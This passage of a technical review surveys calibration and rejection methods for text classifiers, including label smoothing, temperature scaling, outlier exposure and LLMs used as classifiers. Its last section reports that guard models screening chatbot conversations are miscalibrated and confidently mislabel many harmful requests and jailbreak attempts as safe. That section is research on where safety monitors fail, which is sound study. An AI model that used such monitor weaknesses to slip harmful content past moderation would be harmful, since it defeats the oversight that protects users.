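In an appendix, Xia and colleagues report a small experiment on text. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on IMDB film reviews using label smoothing with α = 0.6, which sets the targets for the two labels at 0.7 and 0.3. The smoothed network made fewer errors overall, but it had a larger area under the risk-coverage curve and more errors among its most confident predictions. This agrees with the results on images. However, the smoothing was far heavier than the usual α = 0.1 and the LSTM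 was not a pre-trained encoder, so the result is weak evidence about BERT or RoBERTa.

### A repair that needs many labels

If a high top logit signals a mistake in a smoothed network, a rejection score can use that information. Logit normalisation does this after training. It subtracts the average logit from every logit and then replaces the confidence with

largest logit / (Σ |z_k|^p)^(1/p),

where the engineer chooses the power p on held-out data. Suppose two images each have two large logits, 20 and 18 for one and 12 and 10 for the other, with about a thousand others near zero. The confidence is about 0.88 for both. With p = 2 the normalised scores are 0.74 and 0.77, so the image with the higher top logit now ranks lower.

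In Xia and colleagues' tests, this undid most of the damage from smoothing on ImageNet and in labelling the pixels of street scenes. It made little difference to networks trained without smoothing, whose top logit provides no such extra information.

The repair doesn't work for text tasks with two labels. After the average is subtracted, the logits are d/2 and −d/2, and the score is 2^(−1/p) for any d. With p = 2, every input would get 0.71. With three labels, the score still ignores the overall size of the logits, so (2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.02, 0.02) get the same score, although their confidences are 0.75 and 0.37. Someone who wants to reject doubtful text on such a task would do better to compare a smoothed and an unsmoothed model directly than to rely on this repair.

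### Mixup, focal loss and temperature scaling

Calibration methods other than label smoothing can also harm the ranking. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested several calibration methods on images. The table gives the AUROC for telling right from wrong predictions on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs.

| Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
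|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.819 | 0.907 |
| Wide residual network | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.919 |
| DenseNet | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.845 | 0.923 |
| ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.860 | 0.913 |

Ordinary training had the highest AUROC on all four networks. Label smoothing lowered it by far the most, by six to nine points. Focal loss lowered it by about one point at most, and on the ResNet-110 the difference was well within the variation between runs, even though focal loss had cut that network's ECE from 4.1% to 1.6%. A large improvement in calibration therefore did not improve the ranking, though it did little harm either. On CIFAR-100 the drops in AUROC were smaller, with label smoothing lowering the ResNet-110's from 0.850 to 0.829.

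Zhu and colleagues observe that these methods reduce overconfidence partly by making the network underconfident in its correct predictions. Under label smoothing, the confidences of correct and incorrect predictions overlapped more.

The harm from smoothing depends on how strict the threshold is. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the ResNet-110's correct CIFAR-10 predictions, 44.8% of its mistakes were also accepted with smoothing and 45.0% without. The harm must therefore be among the more confident predictions, which is consistent with the near-zero coverage on ImageNet. Smoothing might make no difference to a system that rejects only its few most doubtful inputs, but it could badly degrade one that accepts only near-certain predictions.

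Temperature scaling can change how these inputs rank by confidence because there are ten or a hundred classes. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the temperature on held-out images, detection got slightly worse. Even fitting it on the test images themselves barely improved detection.

However, calibration and ranking need not conflict. Zhu and colleagues improved both by training networks towards "flat minima", weight settings where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They reason that such networks keep a wider margin between the confidences of right and wrong predictions.

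### Mistakes on text: a smaller and less consistent effect

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) provide a more relevant comparison for text in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*. They fine-tuned BERT-base with and without label smoothing and used the model's confidence to decide which predictions to reject. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve in percent, first without smoothing and then with it. DNLI is an inference dataset built from dialogue, and MRPC is a second paraphrase dataset.

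| Trained on | Familiar text | New sources | Adversarial datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.78 → 2.70 | 23.34 → 22.42 | 32.40 → 31.70 |
| MNLI | 5.47 → 5.18 | 16.48 → 16.94 | 28.39 → 28.55 |
| DNLI | 7.36 → 5.13 | 53.59 → 53.04 | 51.85 → 53.67 |
| QQP | 2.00 → 2.08 | 31.72 → 27.92 | 60.90 → 61.92 |
| MRPC | 6.13 → 6.08 | 40.46 → 39.05 | 63.88 → 64.99 |

Smoothing lowered the area in four of five cases on familiar text and in four of five on text from new sources. It raised the area in four of five cases on the adversarial datasets, which contain examples designed to expose known weaknesses, such as pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. Most of the changes are small, and none resembles the collapse on ImageNet.

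The area depends on accuracy as well as ranking. A classifier that ranked its predictions at random would have an area equal to its error rate, so any method that reduces errors tends to lower the area, even if it doesn't improve the ranking. The fall from 7.36 to 5.13 on DNLI could therefore come from fewer errors or from better ranking. Xia and colleagues' result is clearer, because their networks ranked predictions worse despite making fewer errors.

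There is also reason to expect less harm in fine-tuned BERT. The gradient explanation depends on some inputs being fitted worse than others, and pre-training may leave fewer inputs badly fitted. Xia and colleagues likewise found a weaker effect in small experiments on tables of customer data, and suggested that those data were easier to fit. Neither study tests this explanation on a pre-trained text model.

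Smoothing matters little compared with the change of data. For BERT trained on QQP, the average risk was about 2% on familiar text, about 30% on new sources and over 60% on the adversarial pairs, with or without smoothing. Varshney and colleagues also tried averaging many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, and training a second model to predict mistakes. No method consistently and considerably beat plain confidence from an ordinary classifier.

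### Unfamiliar text

Detecting unfamiliar text is a different task from finding mistakes, and a score can do well on one and badly on the other. Xia and colleagues found that the energy score, a popular OOD detector based on the sizes of the logits, was much worse than plain confidence at identifying an image classifier's mistakes. Their results on smoothing therefore don't show how smoothing affects OOD detection, a question they leave to future work.

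There is little direct evidence on text. A direct test would compare the AUROC of the same classifier, trained with and without smoothing or focal loss, on the same unfamiliar text. Varshney and colleagues use confidence to rank mistakes rather than unfamiliar inputs. Kong and colleagues come closer by testing a newsgroup classifier on film reviews, but their detection score can rise just because confidences fall, so it doesn't show whether smoothing improved the ranking.

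With two labels, temperature scaling cannot change the ranking of confidence, which can be shown mathematically without experiments. With more labels, the ranking can change. A very high temperature helped ODIN detect out-of-distribution images, but that doesn't show how a mild temperature fitted for calibration would affect text classifiers.

A fitted temperature can also fail because confidence sometimes rises as inputs become stranger. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024) studied this problem in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, mainly on tabular data such as hospital records. In a network of fully connected layers with ReLU activation, multiplying one input variable by an ever larger factor can drive the confidence towards 1. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only increases the factor needed. Azizmalayeri and colleagues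 instead add a term to the detection score that grows when activations in the last hidden layer exceed their usual range. On inputs altered in this way, the term improved the AUC of plain confidence by 45.6% on average over five datasets. This failure is less of a concern for BERT, because words come from a fixed vocabulary and can't be scaled like numbers. It still shows that a temperature suited to familiar inputs can fail to help with unfamiliar ones.

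### A training method that improves both

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is an exception to these mostly negative results. Its method normalises the logits during training, whereas the repair for smoothed networks does so afterwards. An earlier method, LogitNorm, divides the logits by their length before computing the loss, so that a network can't lower its loss just by making them all larger. Ding and colleagues instead divide by the average distance from the input's internal representation to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others.

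Plain confidence from a network trained this way on CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 images from similar-looking unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.880 after ordinary training. For more distant images, such as handwritten digits and textures, the AUROC rose from 0.907 to 0.967. Calibration also improved, with a lower reported ECE.

On ImageNet, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.932 for images unlike the training data, but only from 0.760 to 0.769 for similar images, where the original LogitNorm lowered it to 0.746. The training also changes the network's internal representations, which Ding and colleagues set out to improve, so better calibration may not be what improved detection.

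The method would also need changing for two labels. The gap between two logits is proportional to the input's distance from the boundary between them, so their ratio is the same for every input on the same side. The loss would no longer distinguish clear cases from borderline ones.

### Does low confidence mean unfamiliar?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment of this kind can solve the basic problem. Confidence reflects how sure a classifier is about which of its labels applies, not whether the input comes from the training distribution. A film review that praises the acting and condemns the plot is familiar but ambiguous, so a good classifier should have low confidence in either label. A complaint about a "terrible, useless" kettle is unfamiliar to a classifier of film reviews, but its words point clearly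 to one label, so confidence can be high.

They found both kinds of failure in image classifiers. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so uncertainty about the label is appropriate. Confidence separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident on pictures of striped textures as on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 models, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

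Better calibration doesn't answer this argument. It would make the confidence a more accurate estimate of whether the predicted label is right, which is still the first question. Li and colleagues go further and argue that the network may lack the necessary information altogether. Training a classifier to tell cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. They trained a simple detector on the internal features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has, and it still couldn't fully separate the harder cases.

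Their example from text is less convincing. They tested whether the uncertainty of BART, a pre-trained language model fine-tuned on MNLI, could pick out sentence pairs from SNLI. A threshold that accepted 95% of the MNLI pairs also accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs, which is no better than chance. But SNLI has the same task and labels as MNLI, so if BART classifies the SNLI pairs well, users should want it to be confident about them. The threshold also accepted 92% of the pairs from QNLI, which is more worrying because QNLI asks whether a passage answers a question, and MNLI's labels don't fit that task.

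How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. A system that wants to avoid wrong answers doesn't need to know where a text came from. Varshney and colleagues point out that rejecting every OOD input would be too cautious, since models answer many of them correctly. Such a system should measure uncertainty about the label, and the only problem is that classifiers measure it badly on new text. Li and colleagues themselves distinguish between generalising to new sources and detecting them, and acknowledge that plain confidence still competes with more elaborate detectors on standard benchmarks.

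This defence fails for a shuffled sentence or a request that fits none of the labels, because any answer the system accepted would be wrong. For these inputs, rejecting errors is the same task as detecting bad inputs, and a classifier trained only on valid, labelled text may not have learned the features it needs to do this.

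## Training on invalid and outlying text instead of calibrating

Calibration methods use only ordinary text, so any effect on how a classifier handles gibberish is incidental. A more direct approach is to add bad inputs to the training data and teach the classifier how to respond to them. Gupta and colleagues tried this after calibration had barely changed RoBERTa's answers to scrambled sentences. Training on bad inputs worked much better than calibration, but mainly on the kinds of damage the classifier had seen in training.

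### Three remedies for gibberish

The simplest remedy is to leave the temperature-scaled RoBERTa unchanged and reject any input on which its confidence falls below a threshold. To choose the threshold, Gupta and colleagues tried every value from 1/K to 1 in steps of 0.001 on held-out examples. Among the values that kept accuracy on intact text within three points of the original, counting each rejected valid text as an error, they chose the one that caught the most invalid text.

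Temperature scaling adds little to this remedy. With two labels, it cannot change which inputs have the lowest confidence, so it only makes the search finer. Raw confidences of 0.998 and 0.999 are one step of 0.001 apart, but at a temperature of 3.21 they become 0.874 and 0.896, which are 22 steps apart.

The other two remedies train on invalid text. Gupta and colleagues took a random half of the training examples, applied all nine of their destructive transformations, and continued training the fine-tuned model on the intact and damaged texts together. One version adds a penalty meant to make the model unsure about the damaged texts. They print its loss as

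cross-entropy on valid text + λ × entropy on invalid text,

with λ = 0.1. The sign of the entropy term is the opposite of what they intend. Entropy is zero at complete certainty, so minimising this sum would reward certainty about gibberish. The term needs a minus sign. The experiments presumably used the right one, because agreement fell to an average of 35% and confidence on invalid text fell as well. A model trained this way still has no means of rejecting an input, so Gupta and colleagues combined the penalty with a threshold.

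The remaining remedy is to add an "invalid" label and train with ordinary cross-entropy. This gives the softmax a "none of these" option, which it normally lacks.

The table gives accuracy on intact text, followed by the share of invalid inputs that each remedy caught.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no remedy | Accuracy, threshold only | Accuracy, entropy penalty and threshold | Accuracy, extra label | Caught, threshold only | Caught, entropy penalty and threshold | Caught, extra label |
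|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.31% | 83.40% | 86.11% | 85.44% | 57.95% | 89.22% | 97.10% |
| SNLI | 90.87% | 88.01% | 89.65% | 90.88% | 54.68% | 93.54% | 98.41% |
| QQP | 90.70% | 90.25% | 90.29% | 90.08% | 29.20% | 88.72% | 95.24% |
| MRPC | 89.46% | 89.46% | 88.24% | 88.73% | 36.82% | 99.43% | 99.78% |
| SST-2 | 94.04% | 90.37% | 92.66% | 92.78% | 35.79% | 95.41% | 96.35% |

On MNLI, SNLI and SST-2, the threshold alone lost the most accuracy and caught the least gibberish. It never changes a label, so it loses accuracy only by rejecting valid texts that RoBERTa had classified correctly. It rejected 3.9% of all intact MNLI pairs that way.

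The extra label caught the most gibberish on every dataset, but on MNLI and QQP it lowered accuracy slightly more than the entropy penalty did. Which of the two is better on those datasets depends on how much of the input is gibberish. If a wrong label, a rejected valid pair and an accepted piece of gibberish are equally bad, the extra label beats the entropy penalty on MNLI once gibberish makes up about 8% of the inputs. It beats doing nothing at about 2%, while the threshold alone does so at about 6%.

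When the training data contained many damaged examples built from the network's gradients, the model sometimes stopped learning and gave every input the same label. Gupta and colleagues solved this by using fewer of these examples.

The choice of damaged text also matters. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes a similar penalty, applied to texts made by deleting words for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. Training with this penalty did not reduce accuracy on intact text, and the same deletion procedure then left longer texts that made more sense to people. Training on texts cut at random to the same lengths did not have this effect. The useful examples seem to be those on which the model is wrongly confident, and random damage doesn't reliably produce them.

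### Damage the network has not seen

The extra label's 97% on MNLI comes from a test on the same nine kinds of damage the model had trained on. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained models on one kind at a time and tested each model on all nine. The table shows the share of invalid inputs caught for some combinations of training and test damage. CopySort uses a sorted copy of the premise as the hypothesis, Drop deletes the less important words, Replace overwrites them, and PBSMT strings together phrases typical of a label.

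| Trained on | Reverse | CopySort | Replace | Drop | PBSMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 99.8% | 99.4% | 41.5% | 29.3% | 49.3% |
| CopySort | 77.7% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Replace | 87.1% | 3.7% | 99.1% | 19.3% | 65.2% |
| Drop | 95.2% | 97.7% | 82.9% | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| PBSMT | 41.3% | 36.5% | 76.6% | 58.6% | 98.6% |

A network trained on sorted text caught 99.8% of reversed text, so it must have learned more than alphabetical order. It seems to have learned some general way to detect jumbled words. But that helps little when half the words are missing and the rest are still in order, and the network caught only 29% of those inputs.

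CopySort is the extreme case. Its hypotheses are jumbled and contain exactly the words of the premise, so a network can recognise them by either sign or by both together. Hypotheses with words dropped have neither sign, and a network trained on CopySort caught fewer than 1% of them. A network that had learned what makes a sentence valid would have caught both types, so these networks had learned to recognise only particular kinds of damage.

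Drop was the best single kind to train on. A network trained on it caught an average of 87% of the other eight kinds, compared with 33% for one trained on CopySort, possibly because text with dropped words still resembles ordinary text, so the network has to learn subtler signs that also help it detect cruder damage. This didn't extend to PBSMT, whose output the crowd workers had most often judged valid.

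Gupta and colleagues conclude that the protection transfers within a group of similar transformations, and their figures support that, but they don't report how many valid texts each of these models rejected. Some models may have caught more gibberish partly because they rejected more text of every kind. A model trained on Drop could be particularly likely to reject valid text from real users, who often leave out words in search queries and short messages.

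### Low confidence on unrelated text

Invalid text is only one kind of bad input. For text from unrelated sources, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training a classifier to be unsure about a large, varied collection of other data. They called the method outlier exposure. For a classifier with K labels, the loss is

cross-entropy on familiar text − λ × (1/K) × Σ log p_k on outliers.

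The outlier term is lowest when every label has probability 1/K. With three labels and λ = 1, it is 1.10 at that point and 1.61 if the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. It therefore does what Gupta and colleagues wanted their entropy penalty to do.

Label smoothing pushes predictions towards equal probabilities on every training text. Outlier exposure does this only on outliers, so the network can stay confident on familiar text.

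For the text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on newsgroup posts in 20 categories, on questions in 50 categories (TREC), and on film reviews from SST, the collection behind SST-2. They then trained each network for two more passes with Wikipedia sentences as outliers. They tested the networks on outliers from ten other sources, including restaurant reviews, image captions, emails and weblogs, which they had not used as training outliers or to tune the method.

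Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repeated these experiments with a modified loss that also controls confidence on familiar text:

cross-entropy + λ₁ × (training accuracy − average confidence)² + λ₂ × Σ |1/K − p_k|.

The middle term applies to familiar text, and the last term applies to outliers. The network first trains with cross-entropy alone, because its early accuracy is too low to be a sensible target for its confidence.

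In the table, "false alarms" are the familiar texts that a threshold rejects when set to catch 90% of the unfamiliar ones. All three methods score texts by plain confidence.

| Trained on | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, outlier exposure | AUROC, confidence control | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, outlier exposure | False alarms, confidence control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | 0.827 | 0.977 | 0.992 | 42.4% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
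| TREC | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 43.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| SST | 0.616 | 0.893 | 0.938 | 74.9% | 27.3% | 17.9% |

These are large improvements in ranking, which a rejection threshold depends on, and no calibration method has produced similar improvements on text. The printed results for confidence control on SST are identical for two of the ten sources, probably because of a copying error, but leaving one out doesn't change the conclusion.

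The SST result is only partly good, because the unfamiliar sources include film reviews from IMDB and restaurant reviews from Yelp, and nearly all of these can be labelled "positive" or "negative". Outlier exposure raised the AUROC for distinguishing SST from IMDB to 0.859, up from 0.543, mostly because the network became less confident about film reviews from another website. This helps if the goal is to detect new sources, but it hurts if the classifier is meant to work on other film reviews, since a confidence threshold would now reject many that it might have labelled correctly.

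None of the ten sources consists of scrambled text, and Gupta and colleagues did not test their remedies on unrelated but well-formed text. It is therefore unknown whether training on Wikipedia sentences helps a classifier reject scrambled text, or whether training on scrambled text helps it reject unrelated but well-formed text. Neither set of outlier exposure experiments on text used a pre-trained encoder such as BERT.

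### Exposure and calibration together

Outlier exposure can improve calibration too, if the definition of calibration includes unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on images, with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar ones, and counted every prediction on an unfamiliar image as wrong. For a CIFAR-10 network with a temperature fitted on familiar images, the calibration error was 19.4%. Exposing the network to outliers before fitting the temperature reduced it to 9.3%. (They use a root-mean-square error, which penalises large gaps more heavily than ECE does.)

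Confidence still cannot fall below 1/K, so they also tried stretching the scale with

new confidence = (confidence − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

which turns 1/K into zero. This lowered the error to 6.7%. With ten classes the formula barely changes high confidences, but with two labels it turns a justified 0.9 into 0.8. A sentiment classifier would pay for better numbers on gibberish with underconfidence on ordinary reviews.

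The confidence control term of Papadopoulos and colleagues is meant to calibrate a classifier on familiar text, and they report a lower ECE on SST. However, the term uses accuracy on the training data as its target. If a network gets 99% of its training texts right but only 90% of new ones, the term pushes its average confidence towards 99%. The term also matches only the averages, so overconfidence on some texts can cancel out underconfidence on others.

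### Are uniform targets too soft?

Some outliers resemble one label more than the others. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that uniform targets discard this information, an effect they call "over-softening". Their example is an image classifier for cats, dogs and trucks that receives a school bus in training. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, but uniform targets train the network to give all three labels equal probability. Each training step shrinks the difference between two labels' logits in proportion to the difference between their probabilities.

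They propose using the network's own prediction, softened by a temperature, as the target for each outlier. Suppose the school bus gets logits of 3 for truck, 1 for dog and 0 for cat. At a temperature of 2, the target is 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 instead of a third each. The network learns a temperature between 1 and 10 during training, and part of the loss pulls the softened targets towards equal probabilities. The network no longer needs the temperature after training.

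Wan and colleagues tested this only on images. Compared with standard outlier exposure, it reduced the share of clearly different outliers accepted from 54.8% to 46.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 13.1% to 10.6% on CIFAR-10, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. For outliers similar to CIFAR-100 images, the share fell only from 30.7% to 30.1%. Accuracy on familiar images stayed the same or rose slightly.

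The explanation is less secure than the results. In one of the paper's own comparisons, random soft labels for the outliers reduced the 54.8% to 50.2%. These labels contain no information about which class an outlier resembles, yet they produced about half of the gain. Results varied considerably between runs, however. The theoretical argument gives an upper limit, with an unspecified remainder, on how well confidence can separate familiar images from outliers. Showing that this upper limit is lower for uniform targets doesn't prove that they separate the two worse.

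For text, the value of training towards softened predictions would depend on the kind of outlier. A sentiment classifier can reasonably keep leaning towards "negative" on a complaint about a kettle, but its labels for word salad should be random, at least by Gupta and colleagues' standard. A softened prediction always has the same top label as the original, so training towards it does little to change the network's answer. Uniform targets don't favour the old label. Wan and colleagues note that their method loses its advantage when the outliers are far from every known class, because the softened targets then become nearly uniform.

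### Choosing the outliers

Training on bad inputs can be useless if they are poorly chosen. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. This resembles the narrow transfer from CopySort. In their text experiments, they improved detection significantly by processing the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the familiar text, since the network could otherwise separate the two by superficial differences.

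Training only on outliers that closely resemble familiar data is not enough, however. Giving extra weight to the most difficult outliers improved detection of difficult images but slightly weakened detection of plain noise. Variety also helped a CIFAR-10 network, which detected outliers clearly better after training on 30 classes of them instead of ten, though going beyond 50 added almost nothing. The exact source of the outliers mattered less, since books from Project Gutenberg worked about as well as Wikipedia for the SST classifier.

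A large collection of outliers may also contain texts that the classifier should accept. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) discusses a benchmark that deliberately mixes familiar images into the outliers, so that methods have to filter them out before training. It also warns that detectors trained on outliers tend to learn differences between two datasets instead of differences in meaning.

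The best form of rejection isn't settled either. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a separate reject class was less competitive than low confidence across the normal labels, but Gupta and colleagues got their best results with a reject class. This may be because Gupta and colleagues tested on the kinds of damage used in training, while Hendrycks and colleagues tested on new sources. In more recent image experiments by Wan and colleagues, a method with an extra outlier class did slightly worse than standard outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on CIFAR-100.

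### Lost accuracy and unseen inputs

On familiar data, the loss of accuracy is usually small. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ to keep it negligible, and their CIFAR-10 network's error rate rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. Accuracy fell more for Papadopoulos and colleagues, from 75.7% to 73.1% on CIFAR-100, and to 71.3% without the term for confidence on familiar images. They report no such figures for text.

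The larger drawback may appear under domain shift. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure. The exposed network was better at detecting most kinds of new classes, but its accuracy was more than 10% lower on images of known classes whose style had changed. They attribute the drop to training the network to be unsure about a wide range of inputs. A text classifier trained to be unsure about everything except film reviews might similarly become worse at labelling book reviews, but the text experiments above did not measure accuracy on new sources.

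Exposure also gives little protection against bad inputs that closely resemble the familiar data. After Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-100 network to a huge collection of web images, its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images rose only from 0.754 to 0.757. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) raised the AUROC on the same pair from 0.96 to 0.987 by giving a pre-trained network one image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their network was much stronger to begin with, but it also received examples of the exact classes it would have to reject. A developer can provide such examples only for bad inputs that have already turned up.

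Detectors that need no outliers avoid this problem, but their results vary widely. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) scores a text using a language model's representations of its individual tokens (words or parts of words), and can add a limited number of outliers if some are available. Without outliers, it reduced the false positive rate from 27.84% to 4.67% on a summarisation dataset, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% on an English–French translation dataset.

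## Large language models used as classifiers

Instead of training a classifier for each task, many developers now give a large language model the text and a list of labels in a prompt, and take its answer as the prediction. The earlier results on ordinary calibration mostly hold for these models, even though they are trained to predict the next token and most are far larger than BERT. Label smoothing lowers the ECE, temperature scaling helps a little, and accuracy hardly changes. There is much less evidence on invalid text. Nobody seems to have repeated, with large language models, the experiment in which RoBERTa predicted mostly the same labels after sentences were scrambled, however it was calibrated.

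### Where the confidence comes from

A large language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To get the closest equivalent of BERT's confidence, an evaluator applies the softmax to only the logits of the tokens that name the labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe". In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), the evaluator also writes the opening words of the answer, so that the next token should be a label.

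Rescaling the labels' probabilities to sum to one discards some information. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, point out that the original probabilities can add up to less than one, with the remainder on other text. Suppose "safe" has a probability of 0.03, "unsafe" has 0.01, and other tokens share 0.96. The rescaled confidence in "safe" is 0.75, the same as if the two labels had started with 0.75 and 0.25. On a very strange input, the discarded 0.96 might be the best available sign that neither label fits.

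A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This percentage reflects more than the token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal activations explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence on top of what six measures based on token probabilities explained.

Another option is to ask the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence score. If each answer is a single token, this share approaches the token's probability at the sampling temperature. A low temperature therefore inflates the score. For example, with two labels at 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.2 produces about 88% agreement.

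Label smoothing and focal loss involve retraining the model, so they require access to its weights. They act directly on token probabilities, but affect stated percentages and repeated answers only through the text the retrained model generates. Temperature scaling works on label-token probabilities even if a provider hides the logits, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same result. A stated percentage isn't computed from label logits, so it needs a different correction fitted to labelled examples. For repeated answers, a developer can raise the sampling temperature, but this may change the most common answer as well as the level of agreement if the model writes out its reasoning first.

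Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, compared token probabilities, stated percentages and repeated answers as sources of confidence on published case reports from seven diagnostic classes. Averaged over six open models, the ECE was 33% for token probabilities, 16% for stated percentages and 19% for repeated answers. Two of the models did very badly on the task, which inflates the figure for token probabilities, but even without them stated percentages were better calibrated than token probabilities. As with smaller classifiers, the best calibrated confidence was not the best for rejecting mistakes. Token probabilities were best at separating right from wrong predictions, with an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.695 for stated percentages and 0.584 for repeated answers.

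### Label smoothing in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning teaches a raw language model to follow requests by training it on examples of requests with good responses. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that instruction tuning makes models overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then tuned three models on three collections of instructions, with and without label smoothing at α = 0.1. The table gives their results with and without smoothing for one collection, Tulu3Mixture. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions.

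| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU ECE | HellaSWAG ECE | ARC-Easy ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% → 60.3% | 9.6% → 2.8% | 4.4% → 2.1% | 7.8% → 3.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 65.1% → 64.6% | 5.0% → 1.2% | 4.9% → 2.5% | 5.8% → 3.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.3% → 53.1% | 34.1% → 2.0% | 8.2% → 4.1% | 8.6% → 2.9% |

Smoothing lowered the ECE in all 27 combinations of model, instructions and test, and accuracy never changed by more than 1.1 points. (For one collection of instructions, the HellaSWAG results for Mistral and Gemma are identical to the last digit, so one set is probably a copying error.) The tests differ from the instruction data, so this resembles the benefit of smoothing under domain shift, where it improves calibration but not accuracy.

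The explanation must be partly different, however. In BERT, smoothing moved probability to one or two other labels, which lowered confidence by a predictable amount. In a language model, it spreads α over the whole vocabulary. Gemma2 has about 256,000 tokens, so each wrong token gets a target of about 0.0000004, and the best gap between the correct logit and any other is

log(0.9 / 0.0000004) ≈ 14.6,

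compared with 3.3 for three labels. A model that fitted these targets perfectly would still give the right answer nearly 100% when compared only with the other options. The improvement must therefore come from how the training generalises. Huang and colleagues suggest, on theoretical grounds, that smoothing keeps the model's internal representations more varied.

Smoothing helped less in smaller models. It clearly improved the calibration of LLaMA3 with 8 billion parameters, but the benefit shrank at 3 billion and again at 1 billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the combination of a large vocabulary and a small internal representation, which limits how far apart the logits can be. If no logit is more than g below the highest one, the top probability among V tokens is at most

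1 / (1 + (V − 1)e^(−g)).

With g = 12, this limit is 0.84 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but only 0.39 for one of 256,000. If a model cannot become very confident, smoothing has little overconfidence to remove. A temperature below 1 would stretch the logits and raise the limit.

The argument is incomplete because it concerns probabilities over the whole vocabulary, while confidence on a multiple-choice question depends on only a few options. With four answer letters, g = 12 allows a confidence of 0.99998. Gemma2-2B also fits the argument poorly. It is small and has the largest vocabulary of the three models in the table, but it was the most overconfident on MMLU and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues point to its "softcapping", which limits the logits to a fixed range, but by their own argument that should make high confidence harder to reach. The finding about small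 LLaMA models seems better supported than the explanation for it.

### Moderation models

Guard models, which screen chatbot conversations, are language models used as two-label classifiers, and some people deliberately try to mislead them. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets, using the probabilities of the label tokens as the measure of confidence. Even the best calibrated had an average ECE of 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on chatbots' responses, mostly because of overconfidence.

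On conversations in which users tried to get around a chatbot's safety rules, ECE was generally higher for prompts than for responses. WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on these prompts but an ECE of 34.9%, which Liu and colleagues cite as evidence that a guard model can classify attacks well and still be unreliable. But with two labels, that F1 score requires an accuracy of at least 86.6%, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 13.4%. Either the reported ECE is wrong or WildGuard was badly underconfident on many prompts, which would be unusual for it.

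Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on one small set of prompts and applied it to all the ordinary benchmarks. The table gives the average ECE for some of the models before and after temperature scaling.

| Guard model | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5% → 26.3% | 22.7% → 19.4% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1% → 16.1% | 24.0% → 22.0% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% → 14.0% | 18.8% → 18.3% |
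| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 17.8% → 14.6% |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4% → 14.5% |

When the models classified responses, temperature scaling slightly improved the calibration of eight of the nine but worsened that of the best calibrated one. On a set of plainly harmful requests, it reduced Llama-Guard's ECE only from 68.1% to 66.7%. An ECE that high means the model confidently labelled many of the requests safe. Temperature scaling can't change those labels, and because there are only two labels, it can't change the ranking of the requests either. Any apparent gain in resistance to attack would need the usual check on a recalibrated copy.

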